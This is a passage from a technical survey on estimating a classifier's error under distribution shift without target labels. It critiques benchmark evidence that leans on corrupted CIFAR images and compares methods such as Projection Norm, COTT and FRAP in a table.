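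None of these studies retrained a model on unlabelled target questions. The tests of Projection Norm, proxy risk, self-training ensembles and SF-DAP all used classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and Li and colleagues leave language to future work. Retraining-based estimates for free-form text may exist, but the tests on classifiers give little evidence of how accurate they would be. Two answers can also mean the same thing in different words, so counting disagreements would require a way to judge meaning, which would introduce its own errors.

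### Two weaknesses in the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from corrupted CIFAR images. The standard benchmark applies 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the same test images, so the 95 resulting target sets are far from independent. Every set has the same class frequencies as the source, so COT's assumption that these frequencies stay the same always holds. Retraining also gave much less benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than Lee, Woo and colleagues found on other data.

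CIFAR also affects the ranking of methods in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Their "natural shift" for CIFAR-100 is the ordinary test set, which has no intended shift. ATC should be almost exact there, because it sets its threshold to reproduce the error on held-out source data, but its estimate was off by 12.65 points. On re-collected CIFAR-10 images it was off by 12.00 points, compared with about 3 in the tests by Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. Errors this large must have a cause other than distribution shift, perhaps the use of held-out images that the networks had been trained on.

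FRAP ranks first overall, but four of its six first places are on CIFAR. Without the four CIFAR rows, its average error is 6.9 points, higher than COTT's 5.2 and ATC's 6.7.

The second weakness is that researchers often calibrate an estimator on shifts like the ones they test it on. Even when R squared is near 1, the line has been fitted to the same target sets whose errors it is supposed to predict. A user would have to find that line without those sets' labels. Garg and colleagues point out that creating suitable labelled sets in advance requires knowing a good deal about the coming shift, and the line they fitted on familiar subtypes did poorly on new subtypes.

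Deng and colleagues ran a more demanding test by fitting lines on corrupted images and applying them to real image collections. The nuclear norm stayed close to its line. ATC and difference of confidences had looked good on the corrupted images, but they moved away from their lines on sketches and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

### The methods side by side

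All the methods in the table need *f* and unlabelled target inputs, and the second column lists what else each one needs. None of the methods can detect a pure concept shift.

| Method | Other data needed | Training cost | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed disagreement | Labelled source data | One more model | Models from different seeds are calibrated as a group on the target | Far too low on new subtypes |
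| Agreement-on-the-line | Labelled source data | Several models, or checkpoints from one run | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Wildlife and tumour images; lightly fine-tuned models |
| Projection Norm | Labelled source data; shifted sets with known error | Two short fine-tuning runs | Distance relates to error in the same way for every shift | Too high under label shift, too low on adversarial images |
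| Reverse testing | Labelled source data | One model per target set or image | Bad pseudo-labels lead to mistakes on the source | Misses mistakes that do no harm on the source |
| Proxy risk | Labelled source data | One adapted model, then a search for disagreement | At least one check model is good | Changed class frequencies |
| Self-training ensembles | Labelled source data | Typically five models and five rounds | The ensemble is right or diverse where *f* is wrong | Depends on choosing the right kind of ensemble |
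| SF-DAP | Almost none | One adaptation run | The size of the added image change suits the shift | Does not follow a model that keeps adapting |
| Dis² | Labelled source data | Several linear critics | The true labels are no worse for *f* than the critic's | Domain-adversarial features |
| Detectron | Labelled source data | Up to five models per batch, plus calibration | More disagreement means more error | Gives an alarm, not an error rate |
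| COTT | Labelled source data | None | Class frequencies stay the same | Too high on comments with changed class frequencies |
| FRAP | Labelled source data; a general model | None | The general model knows the target classes | Inaccurate on digits; weak when *f* is confidently wrong |
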